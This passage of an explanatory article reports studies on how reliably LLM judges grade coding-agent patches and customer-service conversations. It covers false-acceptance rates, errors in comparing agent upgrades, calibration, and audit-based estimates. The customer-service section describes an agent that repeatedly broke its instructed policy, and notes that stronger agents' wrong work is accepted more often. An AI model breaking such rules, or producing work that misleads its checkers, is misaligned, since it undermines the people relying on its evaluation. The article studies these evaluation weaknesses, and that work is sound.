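Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between the two values. A small difference in J does not guarantee a reliable comparison. On maths questions, the two models were within half a point of each other and their J values did not differ detectably, but the same correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

### Twenty upgrades and three judges

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) measured how much a judge's error rates change between real versions of a coding agent. The data were 35 public submissions of mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent that people have run with many different models. Li settled on 20 pairs of successive versions before collecting any verdicts for the main experiment. Twelve were model upgrades, such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, and the other eight changed things like reasoning effort or the agent's own software.

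The judges graded each submission's patches for 250 SWE-bench Verified issues, with the benchmark's tests as the reference standard. They received only the project's name, the issue and the patch, and could not open other files or run anything. Three judges graded 8,743 patches each. A fourth, Claude Opus 5.5, became unavailable partway through.

| Judge | Wrong patches accepted (median agent) | Range across agents | Correct patches rejected (median agent) |
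|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 22.2% |

GPT-6 Sol's 40% is close to the 45% for Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort in the experiment by Shen and colleagues. The patches GPT-6 Sol judged were easier because they had failed the benchmark's tests, but unlike Opus, it could not run code.

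The ranges across agents are more worrying than the medians. GPT-6 Sol accepted 2% of one agent's wrong patches and 69% of another's. Some of that spread is noise, because the best agents had few wrong patches, and some comes from the agents failing on different issues.

### Upgrades that only the judges could see

All three judges ranked the 35 agents fairly well. Kendall's τ with the test-based ranking was 0.71 to 0.79, so they put about 86% to 90% of pairs in the right order. Many of those pairs were easy to order because the agents' success rates ranged from 20% to 78%. Successive versions are much closer together, and half of the 20 pairs of successive versions differed by less than five percentage points.

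For each pair, Li calculated a 95% interval for the difference in success, once from the test results and once from each judge's verdicts. The tests showed an improvement for nine pairs and were inconclusive for eleven. The judges' verdicts led to a different conclusion from the tests in 11 of the 60 comparisons (20 pairs times three judges). In three, the verdicts missed an improvement that the tests had detected, and in the other eight, they showed an improvement where the tests were inconclusive.

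One pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after a switch to high reasoning effort and newer agent software. Measured by the tests, the success rate changed by −0.4 points, with an interval from −5.2 to +4.4. Based on GPT-5 mini's judgments it rose by 8.0 points, and based on GPT-6 Sol's it rose by 9.6, with both intervals above zero.

The eight upgrades may have been real. In six of them, the new version also did better on the tests, but not by enough to rule out chance. None of the 20 pairs produced confident but opposite results from a judge and the tests. The danger for a team is being surer of an upgrade than the evidence allows.

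The judges disagreed with the tests in 11 of 60 cases, which is also a lower rate than Li got from simulated judges that were just as accurate but whose errors did not depend on the agent. The simulated judges disagreed with the tests about a third of the time, because such errors shrink every difference between versions and make a judge miss real improvements. The real judges' errors tended to favour the better version, which probably offset some of the shrinkage. On average, the real judges overstated the gain by 2.8 points, compared with an average gain of about 6 points on the tests.

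*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) found the same contrast between easy and close comparisons in customer-service agents. It tested 25 combinations of model and temperature on tau2-bench, where agents talk to simulated customers and change records in a database. Claude Opus 4.8's ranking of the agents correlated at 0.94 with the benchmark's own scoring. But when two agents' success rates were less than 10 percentage points apart, the judge preferred the worse one 31% of the time, compared with under 1% for wider gaps.

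Averaging four judges left that 31% unchanged because the judges misjudged the same pairs. Declining to choose whenever the gap was within the margin of sampling error cut misjudgments to about 15% of the remaining pairs. For coding agents, the majority vote of Li's three judges still disagreed with the tests on three of the 20 pairs.

### Stronger agents' mistakes are more convincing

To separate the effect of the agent from that of the issue, Li compared how often a judge accepted an agent's wrong patches with how often it accepted other agents' wrong patches for the same issue. The more issues an agent solved, the more often the judges accepted its wrong patches relative to those of other agents. The table gives Spearman's ρ between an agent's success rate and this difference in false acceptance.

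| Judge | 35 mini-SWE-agent submissions | 8 OpenHands submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.87 | 0.95 |

For mini-SWE-agent, this like-for-like comparison found that the judges' false acceptance rate was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. The judges also accepted a larger share of the stronger agents' correct patches, but that increase was smaller, so J was lower for the stronger agents.

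Li added the eight submissions from OpenHands, a different coding agent, in a follow-up after seeing the first results. The pattern also appeared there, so it isn't peculiar to mini-SWE-agent. But the follow-up used the same 250 issues, so it doesn't show that the pattern holds for other tasks, and it included no pairs of successive versions.

Nobody has established why this happens. Stronger agents may write patches that look more complete even when they are wrong. The submissions also differed in date, budget and model, so capability may not be the cause.

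Li tested whether agents' closing messages make judges more likely to accept incorrect patches. The judges graded 2,100 patches by 21 agents, each on its own, with the agent's closing message, and with a closing message the same agent had written for another issue. Adding the matching message changed the false acceptance rate by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, indistinguishable from no effect. An agent's full record of its work could still have an effect, since such a record misled the reading verifier in one case Jain and colleagues describe.

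Another idea was that judges accept wrong patches that are almost correct, which should be more common on issues that many agents can solve. But all three judges accepted fewer wrong patches on those issues.

A common safeguard is to have the judge regrade a fixed set of patches with known results. This can reveal a change in the judge, but it would not show how well the judge catches the new version's mistakes, because the old patches contain none of them.

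### What calibration did to real comparisons

Li also corrected each new version's judged score using the judge's error rates on the old version. This increased the error in 59 of the 60 comparisons and raised the average from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

Low J values account for much of this. The judges' median J on these versions was between 0.19 and 0.38, so dividing by J makes any error roughly three to five times as large. In 35% of the comparisons, the corrected success rate was below 0% or above 100% and had to be set to 0% or 100%, whichever was nearer.

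Dividing by a small J also magnifies ordinary sampling noise. In simulations where the judge's error rates varied between issues but not between agents, the correction made the average error 1.7 times as large. With the real judges, the correction made it 5.2 times as large, so the changes in their error rates between agents clearly mattered too.

The correction increased the error more for some judges than for others. On the patches that Claude Opus 5.5 managed to grade, its average error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points, but that is still no reason to apply the correction.

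### Auditing both versions

The safer method is to establish the real results for both versions on a random sample of issues. The judge, which has graded every issue, can then help to correct for an unrepresentative sample:

estimated gain = audited gain + w × (judged gain on all issues − judged gain on audited issues)

Suppose a team audits 80 of 250 issues and finds a real gain of 10 points. The judge's scores show a gain of 12 points on those 80 issues but only 8 on all 250, which suggests that the sample slightly favored the new version. With a weight w of 0.2, the estimate becomes 10 + 0.2 × (8 − 12) = 9.2 points.

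Because the sample is random, any bias the judge has towards one version affects both judged gains equally on average and cancels out. The team chooses w to make the estimate as precise as possible, so an uninformative judge gets a weight near 0. Statisticians call this version of the method PPI++.

In Li's simulated audits of 80 issues, adding a judge narrowed the 95% interval for the gain only slightly, from 14.9 points wide to 14.2, or about 5%. Fixing w at 1 widened it to 19.8 points. Intervals based on the judges' verdicts alone contained the true difference in only 80% of comparisons, compared with about 94% for the audited intervals.

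The saving is small because two versions of an agent mostly solve the same issues. Only the issues that one version solves and the other doesn't affect the comparison, and the judges were worse at telling right from wrong on those. The median correlation between the judged and real differences, issue by issue, was just 0.21. With ρ for that correlation, d for the share of issues on which the results differ and Δ for the true gain, the number of issues needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% level is about

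n = 7.85 × (d − Δ²) × (1 − ρ²) / Δ²

If the two versions' results differ on a quarter of the issues, detecting a gain of 5 points takes about 780 issues without a judge and 740 with one. Both numbers exceed the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

Close versions can be hard to tell apart even from test results. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, used test results to compare each of the top 30 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with the next one down, and found that none of the 29 differences was statistically significant. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, applied a stricter rule that also required a gap of at least two points, and found that 39 of the 45 pairs among the top ten remained unsettled.

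If good tests already exist for every issue, a team can run them on both versions. Audits are more useful where each correct verdict takes an expert's time. Li suggests a rough minimum of 40 tasks, because the intervals become too narrow with smaller samples, but 40 tasks would reveal only large differences.

### How far faulty tests could explain the results

All these error rates are calculated as if the benchmark's tests were correct, but SWE-bench's tests pass some wrong patches and fail some good ones. Li had GPT-5.5 re-examine 489 patches. For each patch, Li gave it the issue, the official fix and the tests, but not the patch's test result or the judges' decisions.

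GPT-5.5 disagreed with the tests on 23% of the patches that failed them but that most judges accepted, and on 49% of the patches that passed but that most judges rejected. When the tests and all three judges agreed, it disagreed with them only about 3% of the time. So some of the judges' apparent errors were probably correct verdicts, particularly when they rejected a patch that had passed weak tests.

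Faulty tests could also explain the link between capability and false acceptance, if a larger share of stronger agents' failed patches were actually correct. The check found no sign of this, as GPT-5.5 disputed the failures of strong and weak agents about equally often. Adjusting for the disputes lowered the average false acceptance rates by two to four points but hardly changed the correlation between false acceptance and success.

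This check is reassuring but not conclusive. GPT-5.5 may overlook the same problems as the judges, and it examined at most five accepted failures per agent, so it could have missed a modest trend. Li prepared the same patches for two human reviewers, who had not yet labelled any. The check also can't show which of the eight disputed upgrades were real improvements. If the tests were too strict on a new version's patches, a judge that declared an improvement may have been right.

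### When the judge and the benchmark measure different things

The clearest reversal in Li's study was in customer service. On retail tasks from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, GPT-4o's success rate was 9 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but GPT-6 Sol judged it to be 17.8 points higher, with an interval from 11.8 to 24.1.

The agents' instructions prohibited writing to the customer and using a tool in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. The benchmark doesn't test for this because it checks only the final state of the database, but the judge's prompt required the agent to follow the policy. GPT-6 Sol rejected many of Claude's successful conversations and cited the rule in about a third of those rejections. This is like the case in the first table where the judge accepts fewer of the new version's correct patches.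 A company that cares about the rule might agree with GPT-6 Sol, so it has to decide what counts as success before comparing agents.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows that a judge can be very repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, graded 2,160 tau2-bench conversations twice each. It gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of cases but agreed with the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2%. It passed 99% of the conversations that the benchmark passed, but also 92% of those that the benchmark failed, which gives a J of about 0.06.

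The benchmark's scoring also made mistakes. It agreed with 82% of human labels of whether the agent had handled the request correctly, compared with 58% for GPT-4.1 mini, when the results were weighted to represent all the conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger judge, reached 74% on the labelled sample. When Im also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the company's policy document, its agreement fell to 58%, and it judged 40 of the 55 conversations that people had marked as correct in every respect to be failures.
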